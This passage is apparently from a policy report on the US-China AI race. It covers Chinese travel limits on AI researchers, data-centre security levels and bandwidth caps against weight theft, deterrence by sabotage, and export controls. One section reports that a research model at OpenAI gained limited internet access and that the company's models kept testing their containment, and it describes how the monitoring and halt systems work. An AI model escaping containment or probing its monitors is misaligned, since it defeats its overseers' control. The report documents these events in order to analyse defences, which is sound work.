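These rules don't confirm Bloomberg's report from May, because they let officials stop a person they consider dangerous, whereas the reported system makes everyone on a list ask first. They do give officials a public legal basis for refusing permission. At the end of September, Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026) reported that the lists had grown to include researchers' spouses and children, and that even a short private trip needed permission from Beijing. If the report is right, the reason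 for the change may be that a researcher whose family has to stay behind is much less likely to defect.

### Offers from China, obstacles in America

China also tries to attract researchers with money. The Qiming Plan, a state recruitment scheme, offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. Private employers can pay far more. Semafor reported in May 2026 that a Chinese robotics start-up had advertised an $18 million salary for a chief scientist, and that ByteDance was giving its AI staff special stock options to keep them from joining competitors.

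Some of the recruits come from America. Manycore, a software company in Hangzhou, was planning to hire nearly 100 AI engineers in March 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported interest from US-trained applicants. The magazine suggested that many were Chinese students unsure whether they could stay in the United States. Others were experienced engineers who had given up jobs in Silicon Valley. Returnees interviewed by The Economist mentioned good jobs, interesting work and being near family, though some complained of long hours and thought American research was still stronger.

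US policy has helped Chinese recruiters. Since 2018 Chinese students have faced visa delays and repeated proposals to restrict or ban them. Prosecutors charged several Chinese researchers in high-profile cases, many of which later collapsed. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it about researchers' ties to China.

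Some unhappy researchers change employers but stay in America. The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) describes Yao Shunyu, who moved from Anthropic to Google partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat. The same article reports that many Chinese researchers in America avoid travelling abroad for fear that officials won't let them back in. In China, an Alibaba engineer may need permission to visit San Francisco, so both countries discourage the trips that would bring these researchers together.

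Some of the most prominent returnees are professors. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* reports that a growing number are leaving, led by senior scientists. An early example is Zhu Songchun, who left Los Angeles in 2020 and now directs Beijing's institute for general AI. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* attributes his move to generous funding in Beijing and to suspicion and neglect in America. It also states that no prominent researcher is publicly known to have moved from a Western AI company to a Chinese one. That is hard to reconcile with Fortune's account of engineers leaving Silicon Valley, unless "prominent" means very senior.

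### Do travel limits protect secrets?

Travel limits can protect only what researchers have not published. DeepSeek releases its model weights along with papers explaining many of its methods, so a foreign competitor can learn a good deal without meeting anyone. An employee who wanted to sell unpublished work could send it in an encrypted message. The limits work better against careless conversation at foreign conferences and against people leaving permanently for jobs abroad.

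Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Times Higher Education that when researchers move, they take "tacit knowledge" with them, such as a sense of which research questions are most useful. Lee was worried about America losing such knowledge, but a California company could also gain it by hiring from DeepSeek. A few dozen people probably know most of a laboratory's unpublished methods, so a government that cares about secrecy has good reason to want them to stay.

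But researchers who talk to competitors abroad may also learn which approaches those competitors have abandoned, which could save months of experiments on scarce chips. The side that is behind usually has more to learn from these conversations than to reveal. Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the three best papers at NeurIPS 2025, which met in San Diego with satellite events in Mexico City and Copenhagen. Some of the team's members may now need approval to attend an event in any of those cities. They can still publish and join video calls, though people tend to be less candid about failures on a recorded call than in person.

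The limits could also put off the people China is trying to bring home. A researcher in California who takes a job in Hangzhou now risks losing the freedom to leave, and perhaps their family does too. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent. Because officials have published no criteria, even a junior researcher can't be sure of staying off the list. An ambitious graduate might leave China early, before becoming important enough to need permission.

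Nobody has yet measured such an effect. The Economist's latest figures come from a conference in December 2025, five months before the approval requirement became known, and people often plan an international move a year or more ahead. If the share of foreign-trained Chinese authors working in China falls below 28% over the next few years, the limits will be one plausible explanation, along with any change in American visa policy.

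China was already keeping more of its AI researchers before it restricted their travel. By 2025, just over two-thirds of NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees were working in China, so broad limits address a problem that was shrinking. Limiting travel for a few hundred people with valuable secrets could do Beijing more good than harm. Extending the limits to several thousand would restrict many people who know little that a rival would want, and would give far more researchers abroad a reason not to return.

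### No secure campus so far

In AI 2027, China's best researchers join a single collective by about mid-2027 and eventually move into guarded housing beside the country's largest data centre. The scenario was right that Beijing would treat leading AI researchers as a strategic asset and claim authority over people at private companies. So far, Beijing has used that authority only to restrict travel abroad. No report describes officials telling researchers where in China to live or which company to work for.

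The competition for staff is evidence that Chinese AI companies have not been merged into one national project. If they had been, ByteDance would not need to offer stock options to keep its researchers. Companies could in theory bid for staff while sharing their methods under government orders, but each would then be paying for knowledge it could get free.

The merger could still happen on the scenario's schedule. A list of people who need permission to travel would also be useful for recruiting, so the travel limits make it easier for Beijing to assemble a national team, whether or not anyone intends to.

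One early sign would be well-known names disappearing from published research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. DeepSeek's V4 paper, published in April 2026, still listed its authors.

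## 2024–2026: securing data centres against theft and attack

Travel limits may keep a researcher's knowledge inside China, but they do not protect the files on the researcher's servers, which someone could copy from abroad. Most of the public work on protecting those files and the buildings that hold them is American.

### Five levels, five attackers

For their 2024 RAND report, Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They counted 38 general ways of stealing model weights and defined five security levels based on the kind of attacker each should stop.

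| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary good practice, such as access controls and regular updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, and outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Limits on copying even by authorised staff, and two independent layers of defence |
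| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for models serving customers, and eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything below it. An independent layer is one that should keep working even if all the others fail. Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another, so a company with excellent encryption can still have its weights stolen through one forgotten copy on a badly protected server.

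The definitions are more cautious at the higher levels. An SL4 system can "likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the operations it faces. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A company that took every SL5 measure would therefore have followed the best available advice but could still be vulnerable.

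Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will make attackers with fewer resources more dangerous. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. If criminals get hold of a model like that, defences designed to stop the criminals of 2024 may no longer be enough.

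### The SL5 design

The SL5 Task Force, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology in the United States, published a first draft of a standard for the top security level in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts who work for years, spend up to $1 billion and have knowledge that will not be public for years. That budget is about 2% of what Epoch AI estimates Colossus 2 cost to build.

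The draft is mainly for a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself. Such a model may be worth more to the company as a researcher than as a product, so the company could give up the revenue from customers and cut the model off from the outside world.

The whole research network is air-gapped, with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can still include several sites, even an office in San Francisco, joined by encrypted links. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, in case one has a flaw. The network contains smaller "weight enclaves", the only places where machines can read the weights of the most sensitive models. The company trains and runs those models there, using only code that staff have tested and signed.

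The chips in an enclave have to protect the model weights even from the computers they are plugged into. They would run only signed code, block the host computer from accessing their memory and encrypt whatever they send to one another. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the kind at Abilene, rely on the host's processor for some of these protections, and the security guarantees for commercial chips do not cover physical attacks.

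Employees get one of five clearance levels. For the higher ones, the company interviews candidates and their referees, monitors their work closely and restricts what they may do after they leave. Even people with the top clearance must work in pairs in the protected areas. Thiergart and colleagues call this the closest a private company could come to government vetting, and leave open whether it is strong enough. Aschenbrenner had argued that only a government could do this well enough.

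The buildings follow the US government's rules for rooms that handle highly classified intelligence. They have shielding that keeps electronic signals from leaking out and entrances that stop one person from slipping in behind another, and nobody may bring in a phone.

A company can't add most of this later, because the architect has to plan the shielding and entrances before construction, and a chip designer needs years to add a security feature. The SL5 Task Force wants American developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of choosing to. Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene were all under construction before the draft came out. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, AI will probably be automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5, unless companies change course.

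### How a slow cable protects a large file

The most unusual defence in the draft is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. It works because model weights are far larger than almost anything else that needs to leave.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in about four and a half hours. For SL4, Nevo and colleagues suggest limiting the total data that all cables can carry out of the enclave each year to 5% of the model's size, while the SL5 draft lets each company set its own limit. A 5% limit would allow 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits a second. Copying the whole model would then take 20 years, even if nobody noticed and the cables carried nothing else.

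In AI 2027, Chinese spies copy the weights of Agent-2 in less than two hours. Over these cables, they would have copied about 23 megabytes in that time, or 0.001 per cent of the file.

But a thief may not need the whole file. A compressed copy with 4 bits per parameter can work nearly as well, and Nevo and colleagues think even a quarter of some models' weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities.

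| What the thief needs | Size | Time at one gigabit a second | Time at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full weights | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 20 years |
| A 4-bit copy | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 5 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 15 months |

Most frontier models are outdated after 15 months, but that is a small safety margin for a model that can do AI research. Nevo and colleagues therefore recommend setting the limit as if the weights were at least ten times smaller. In this example, the limit would fall to 2.5 kilobits a second, and even the smallest useful copy would take more than 12 years to steal.

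Output limits for individual researchers can give very little protection when many accounts are used together. One SL3 option allows each approved researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to take a one-terabyte model at that rate, but it could be taken in 20 months through 50 accounts, the number Nevo and colleagues give as an example. The SL4 limit avoids this problem because it applies to all connections combined.

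The experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Whether such a limit is practical depends on what the model is for. If a chatbot's reply is 2 kilobytes, a yearly allowance of 100 gigabytes is enough for 50 million replies. ChatGPT's billion weekly users would use that up in about eight hours if each asked one question a week. A company that kept its model for internal research could manage with far less output, especially if it summarised results inside the enclave before sending them out.

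The limit also protects only large files, because a one-page description of a new training method could be sent out in about a second. RAND has proposed a separate five-level scale for such secrets.

### A centre that only runs models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, describes purpose-built SL5 sites that avoid many of these difficulties by running only finished models and excluding research. They use data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction, so that the connection that brings in questions can't be used to send out model weights. The software is fixed and few people may enter. For the most critical components, engineers use mathematical proofs to check that the design does what it should and nothing else.

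Proofs of this kind are practical only for simple systems that seldom change. A system that runs a finished model can be simple enough, because the operator loads the weights once and the system then receives questions and returns answers. A research cluster is harder to cover because it runs new programs every day, and each change could invalidate a proof.

RAND thinks these centres could be built today with proven technology. Nevo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, but they were writing about companies that train models and serve them to the public. RAND recommends the new centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that their limited connections and fixed software rule out most other uses. An intelligence agency could use one to analyse secret documents, but OpenAI could not run ChatGPT there. RAND is still calling for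 detailed designs and prototypes, so nobody has shown how well such a site would work.

The design also depends on the security of the company that trained the model. If spies steal the weights from that company, protecting the data centre's copy will no longer keep them secret.

### Why research is harder to isolate

Researchers often write new code and want to try it on a real model immediately. Under the SL5 draft, they would first have to get any code that touches protected weights tested and signed. Much of the popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally gives users full access to the weights, which already breaks SL3's rules. According to *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, which even SL2 forbids.

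Training also needs new data from outside the network, and an enemy could plant text designed to corrupt any model that learns from it. The draft requires automatic checks and human review before new data may enter. Thiergart and colleagues concede that nobody can yet reliably detect such text when a capable state has planted it.

Training across several sites becomes much harder. Each enclave must be within a single facility, and no network may connect it directly to another enclave. When two sites train a trillion-parameter model together, each exchange of results is as large as the 16-bit weights, so one exchange would take 20 years at the limit above. Couriers would have to carry the results on encrypted disks instead. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, exchanging results once a day. If a training step takes 20 seconds, each site would work alone for more than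 4,000 steps at a time, and the two copies of the model could diverge widely. Microsoft's linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta could not train a protected model over their cable. The draft lists this among its open questions, and the rule could be relaxed if experts decide that encrypted long-distance links are safe enough.

If the rule stands, strong security will favour whoever has the largest single site. SpaceX could fit a frontier training run into one enclave at Colossus 2. The largest known AI site in China, VNET's at Ulanqab, has less than a tenth as much computing power. A Chinese company that wanted the same protection would have to train a smaller model, wait much longer or send couriers between sites. A secure national project would therefore give China a reason to build something like the zone in AI 2027, even though distant sites can in principle train a model together.

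### What isolation cost OpenAI

The best evidence of how tighter security can disrupt AI research comes from OpenAI, which hurriedly strengthened its protections in 2026 after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

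In August OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Monitoring the models took extra computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference being monitored. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show it is a false alarm, or they are expected to stop the work.

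A second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The two pauses add up to about 25 days, or 7% of a year. Aschenbrenner had said he would accept working at 90% of full speed in return for security, so OpenAI's loss was within that limit. The actual loss could be larger, because many jobs stayed stopped after the August pause ended, or smaller, because researchers could do other work during the pauses. The pauses provided much less isolation than SL5 requires.

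OpenAI then made part of the isolation permanent. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported in October that the company would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training. By November its strongest models were continually testing the containment, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Models can still practise on stored copies of web pages, so they need not lose the ability to use the web.

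These measures were mainly meant to contain OpenAI's own models rather than keep out Chinese spies. The two aims overlap, since a network that a model can't escape also makes it harder to smuggle weights out. But disconnecting a model from the internet is a smaller step than air-gapping a whole research network, which would also cut off employees' computers.

### Where the companies stand

*Security* points out that frontier developers do not publish which security level they have reached. The task force puts all of them below SL5. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the task force's draft, which shows the companies are interested but not that they will comply.

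Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun limiting the bandwidth out of the systems that hold its model weights, a milder version of the cap described above. It has also described a way of running Claude in which only servers verified as trustworthy can read customers' data, and says the same technique could help protect the weights as part of a broader effort.

A developer that rents its chips also depends on the provider's security. Nevo and colleagues recommend that from SL3 upwards, weights be kept on machines that no other organisation shares. They also want every supplier with access to sensitive material to be as secure as the developer. At SL4, they recommend at least a separate room for the developer's hardware. Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX, a rival, so it has to rely partly on SpaceX's guards and technicians.

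American officials have started to write their own rules. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft for the standards agency NIST, examines threats to AI data centres and gaps in existing protection. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the recommendations as basic and traces them to the Trump administration's call for standards for high-security AI data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) had argued in February that frontier training sites should be treated as a separate class because they concentrate so much value in one place. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that companies report attacks to the government and that officials discourage the use of Chinese components. NIST's guidance does not bind private companies, so a developer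 in a race can still decide that full isolation is too expensive.

### Security at Chinese sites

Much less is public about security in China. The country's 2016 Cybersecurity Law requires data centres to defend themselves against domestic and foreign threats, according to New America, an American think tank. China also grades computer systems on a five-level scale, based on how much harm a breach would do. A high grade therefore would not show that a data centre could keep out American intelligence agencies. No known public assessment rates Horinger, Ulanqab or any Chinese developer on RAND's scale.

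In January 2025, days after R1 made DeepSeek famous, the security company Wiz found one of DeepSeek's databases open to anyone on the internet, with users' chats and secret access keys inside. This was a basic mistake that fell well short of SL3. It is weak evidence about DeepSeek's security nearly two years later, and weaker still about Huawei's or Alibaba's.

Chinese developers that publish their weights have less to protect, but DeepSeek still has unreleased models and unpublished methods, and it needs to stop intruders from damaging its training runs.

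Getting trusted hardware is a bigger problem for China than for the United States. The SL5 draft requires a company to know its suppliers and check that components are authentic. Smuggled Nvidia chips come through middlemen who have strong reason to hide the chips' history, and Huawei's 910C also contains foreign parts. An all-Chinese chip would give Beijing more control over this risk.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

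Data centres are also vulnerable to physical attack. At the start of March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another strike landed nearby and damaged an Amazon site in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting, and urged customers to move their work out of the region.

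Amazon divides its data centres in each region into separate groups so that a fire or power failure in one leaves the others running. This protects well against accidents, which rarely happen in two places at once, but the attack on the Emirates impaired two of the three groups there.

These were general cloud sites rather than places where companies train frontier models, but developers also plan to build in the region. OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* sets out a research project on the risks of such sites. They appeal to American companies partly because capacity at home is limited. A host country can offer land and power quickly, but the company then depends on that country's air defences and its relations with its neighbours.

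The main proposals for protecting data centres are air defences, stronger buildings, sites far from hostile borders, and enough spare capacity elsewhere to take over the work. All of them cost money, and some have practical limits. A data centre in a bunker, for instance, would still need a way to remove a gigawatt of heat.

Spreading a model across several sites prevents a single strike from destroying it, but also gives spies more places to steal it from. The SL5 draft leaves room for a compromise in which a company sends an encrypted backup on a disk to a second enclave and never connects the two enclaves.

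Neither country could lose most of its AI computing in one strike. Destroying Abilene would remove about 5% of the AI computing capacity sold worldwide, by ChinaTalk's count. China's two largest known sites together hold about 11% of the computing power in the country, whereas AI 2027 puts 60% in a single zone.

### Can the threat of sabotage prevent a race?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that rivals' ability to attack each other's AI projects could keep the peace. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They consider how a country would respond to a rival rushing to build superintelligence. The rival could dominate everyone else if it succeeded and kept control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. In their view, either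 outcome is bad enough to justify stopping the project.

A country watching a rival's AI project also has ways to stop it, from covert interference to open attacks on data centres. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from rushing for dominance. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and treats it as roughly the situation the great powers are already in. It rejects a secret Manhattan Project of the kind Aschenbrenner expected, because China would notice a huge guarded site in the desert and might attack it before it produced anything.

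Nuclear deterrence is an imperfect analogy because it promises retaliation after an unmistakable attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. A government must therefore decide whether to act on uncertain evidence about the rival's research. Satellites might reveal a new data centre, but not a new training method. There is also no agreed threshold for acting. AI already helps with AI research at the leading companies, and their governments have not said how much help would count as a bid for dominance.

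Even a successful attack might not achieve much. SpaceX took 15 months to build a gigawatt of capacity at Colossus 2, but a developer that lost such a site could move its most important work to other sites while it rebuilt. It would also keep its methods and, if it had a backup, its weights. If AI began to improve very quickly, the attacker might not have time for a second attempt. The argument for attacking is stronger against a country with one dominant site than against the United States, where five companies own dozens.

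An open Chinese attack on Texas could start a nuclear war, so American leaders might not believe a threat to launch one. A threat of covert sabotage is easier to believe. In the Stuxnet operation, which became public in 2010, malicious software damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran replaced them and later enriched more uranium than before. A defender of the theory could reply that deterrence needs only doubt, because a government may hesitate to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project that its rival might wreck, even if the rival has never said what it would do.

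Iran's March strikes showed that a state at war will hit an American company's data centres. They do not settle whether a state would attack to stop an AI project, because Iran was already fighting and had no such aim. The risk of attack also did not discourage Amazon from building in the Gulf.

Strong security could undermine this kind of deterrence. An SL5 site should resist sabotage as well as theft, so a government that expected its rival to finish one soon would have a reason to strike first. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments reduce such dangers by explaining in advance how they would respond, sharing more information about their projects and keeping data centres away from cities. Colossus 2, however, is already in a city of about 600,000 people.

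## 2025–2026: what each side hides and what outsiders can see

A government can't deter a rival's AI project, or agree with the rival to limit it, without knowing roughly what the rival is doing. American and Chinese developers make different things public. Outsiders know where most of the largest American clusters are, but can't download the best models trained on them. Many of the best Chinese models are available to download, but outsiders know little about the chips used to train them.

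### Disclosure item by item

| Item | American developers | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Companies announce most large ones, and permits add detail | Local governments and state media announce many, often without naming the user |
| Chip counts | Companies and landlords often give them site by site | Companies give a few round numbers, rarely tied to a site |
| Model weights | Closed for the strongest models | Open for many of the strongest, but not all |
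| Training methods | Few details | Detailed papers that leave out the data and total cost |
| Unreleased models | Occasional warnings and safety reports | Almost nothing |
| Safety findings | Company reports and some outside assessments, with redactions | Little about internal testing, though anyone can test open weights |

The landlord at Abilene told the public how many Nvidia chips each building holds, but Epoch AI had to work out the number at Horinger from cooling equipment.

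A Chinese company may announce a number without the details needed to interpret it. By June 2026 Meituan, a delivery company, had announced that it trained a model called LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips, without naming the manufacturer. It said each chip had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, used this to rule out Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, and the newer 950. That left Huawei's older 910B or something similar. On that assumption the final run would have taken about 33 days, but Meituan has not published the run's actual length, how often chips failed or how much of their rated speed they achieved, all of which an American official would want to know when judging whether export controls work.

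DeepSeek is similarly selective about what it discloses. The Argentine newspaper El Cronista observes that the company publishes very detailed technical information but not the overall cost of its AI, its current mix of chips or where its data come from.

Export controls give Chinese companies a reason to keep quiet about the chips they use. Allen pointed out in testimony to the House science committee that if DeepSeek admitted training on H100s, which Nvidia could never legally sell in China, it would be confessing to a breach of US law. DeepSeek's papers mention only H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell there for a year. This gives DeepSeek a motive to lie but doesn't show that it did. The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad gives companies a similar motive to hide their rentals.

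### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

Chinese companies give their models away while American companies keep theirs closed, even though China's political system is more secretive. This is mostly because of the companies' commercial positions.

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that nobody else has. If they published the weights, any cloud company could sell the same models without having paid for the research. A company that is behind has less to lose by publishing its weights and can gain more from becoming widely known and used.

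DeepSeek makes money from its models even though anyone can download them. After R1 came out, many Chinese businesses and government bodies connected it to their internal systems, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. DeepSeek earns nothing when they run the model on their own machines. But its largest source of income is business customers who pay to use the model on DeepSeek's machines, because running a large model takes expensive equipment. In February 2025 DeepSeek put R1's revenue at $562,027 a day and its profit at 545% of costs, which implies costs of about $87,000 a day. Publishing its models also helps DeepSeek cope with a shortage of chips, since foreign users can run them on their own machines.

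The exceptions fit this explanation. Nvidia, which makes its money from chips, publishes the weights of its Nemotron models. ByteDance and Alibaba, which have huge customer bases, keep some of their models closed. If a Chinese developer took the lead, it would have the same reason as OpenAI to stop publishing its weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has promised investors that he will keep publishing them, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026).

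Open weights also reveal less than the term suggests. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* treats openness as a matter of degree. Someone who downloads the weights can run and modify the model, but can't see the training data or failed experiments.

### What the DeepSeek leak revealed

In May 2026 DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng spent about four hours answering questions from prospective investors at a private online meeting. A transcript spread across the Chinese internet in July. Feng (2026) writes in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that Liang is so reclusive that only a couple of photographs of him circulate online.

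DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine, and Bloomberg could not verify it. But Fan and Li report that the company suspended its next round of fundraising within days, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had said. His reaction makes a complete forgery less likely, although a founder could also be frustrated by invented remarks.

According to the transcript, Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, fewer than larger internet companies received. Liang considered them equal to about 4,000 recent Nvidia chips. Cunningham finds that four-to-one ratio reasonable for answering users, but estimates that it takes eight to ten Huawei chips to match one Nvidia chip in training a frontier model.

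Those 16,000 chips are equivalent to about 8,000 H100s, probably a small part of what DeepSeek has. The AI Futures Project estimated DeepSeek's share of the world's computing at barely 1%, or around 200,000 H100-equivalents if the world has 20 million. The chips in the leak would then provide only about 4% of the company's computing. Liang reportedly told investors that competitors needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", but ChinaTalk doesn't say how many.

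Outsiders still don't know which chips did the first and most expensive stage of training for DeepSeek's V4 model. DeepSeek optimised V4 for Huawei's chips, and Reuters reported that they did some of the training, but nothing shows that they did this stage. Cunningham calculates that 16,000 Huawei chips could serve most of DeepSeek's users and handle much of the later training, in which a model practises on tasks.

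Liang's remarks about the state are hard to interpret. He told investors, "The government won't give me a single cent," according to the translation in The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology. ChinaTalk doubts he meant it literally and thinks he was probably reassuring investors that DeepSeek would manage its money carefully. A state investment fund did invest in DeepSeek in the same funding round.

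He also said he wanted each new model to help DeepSeek build the next one, before worrying about whether customers find it useful. If the company works that way, its models may do some of their most important work before anyone outside sees them. The dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours, but this is weak evidence about DeepSeek's safety work because investors had little reason to ask.

The company resumed fundraising and reportedly collected $15 billion in October (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). If it lists its shares as planned, outsiders may learn more from its prospectus than they did from the leak, since Z.ai and MiniMax had to disclose their spending on computing.

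### Beijing's limits on sending AI abroad

In the weeks before the leak, Chinese officials were discussing whether foreigners should have access to the country's best models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, including open-weight and unreleased ones. According to one person familiar with the talks, officials also considered making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who may invest in AI start-ups. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the consultations were continuing in late July.

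Chinese legal experts had already suggested a tiered system at a roundtable in May. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or inside China. A journal of the Supreme People's Court printed a summary of the discussion.

The rules that Beijing proposed on 16 October 2026 were a good deal milder. China's Ministry of Commerce, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), lists 23 AI technologies whose export it wants to ban or restrict, covering large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. Companies already have to register before transferring any of them abroad, and must keep doing so until the final list takes effect. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV explained that the rules would cover a large model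 that meets any of these conditions:

- training took more than 10^26 operations
- it has more than 2 trillion parameters
- its capabilities are among the top ten in the world

The rules would also ban exports of any model trained on what China classes as "core data". For other controlled models, the treatment depends on how they reach foreign users, as a ministry spokesperson explained to Xinhua:

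| How the model reaches foreigners | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| They use it through a website, an app or a connection to the developer's servers | Outside the controls |
| The developer publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
| A foreign customer installs it on its own servers | Needs a licence |

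Models and methods already public are exempt. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) suggests that the exemption for online use could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad. Six days after the announcement, the CCTV-linked account reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to publish and license their models overseas. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters.

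Chinese developers have been able to decide for themselves whether to release their models' weights. If Beijing's draft becomes law, they will need a licence to release a sufficiently powerful new model. Officials would grant these licences automatically at first, but could later stop doing so.

Foreigners would struggle to check whether Beijing was applying its own thresholds. Anyone can download Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in summer 2026, and count its 2.8 trillion parameters. But Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used for training, though Chinese officials can ask the company for the figure. Cunningham therefore borrowed LongCat's figure of 35 trillion tokens and estimated that training took 2.4 × 10^25 operations. If Moonshot used four times as much text, K3 would be close to the 10^26 threshold.

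### Washington's limits on using AI

For a few weeks in 2026, the US government went further than China in restricting access to AI models. In June it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. By early July the government had lifted the controls on Fable, after Anthropic added safeguards. Mythos, which is for cybersecurity professionals, was then available only to some "trusted" US organisations, according to The Straits Times.

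This US order stopped foreigners from even querying models whose weights Anthropic has never published. China's draft, by contrast, would let foreigners query a controlled model, but Beijing wants to be told before anyone moves the model itself abroad.

In June, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. But in October, the legal publication Lawfare argued that the Trump administration was in practice operating a licensing system, citing the order to Anthropic and a request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose how the framework works. Without those details, outsiders can't tell what a model would have to do for officials to hold it back.

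### What a satellite can't show

Epoch AI estimates that outsiders can usually measure a data centre's power to within a factor of 1.4 once they have found it. National totals are far less certain, and published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

For AI chips, counting what factories make and what companies buy works better. ChinaTalk's highest estimate of the total computing power available to Chinese companies is less than three times its lowest, and most of the uncertainty comes from rented and smuggled chips.

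Outsiders who know how many chips a country has still can't tell what it uses them for. Water vapour above a cooling tower shows that a data centre is running, but chips give off heat whether they are training a new model or answering users' questions.

If the United States and China agreed not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in China's draft, even perfect satellite images of both countries wouldn't show whether anyone had broken the agreement. A developer whose chips achieve 30% of their rated speed could reach this limit in 90 days with about 21,000 H100-equivalents. At Abilene, those chips would take up 2% of the site. The same training run on Huawei's chips would need about 45 megawatts, the capacity of one of the smaller buildings at Horinger.

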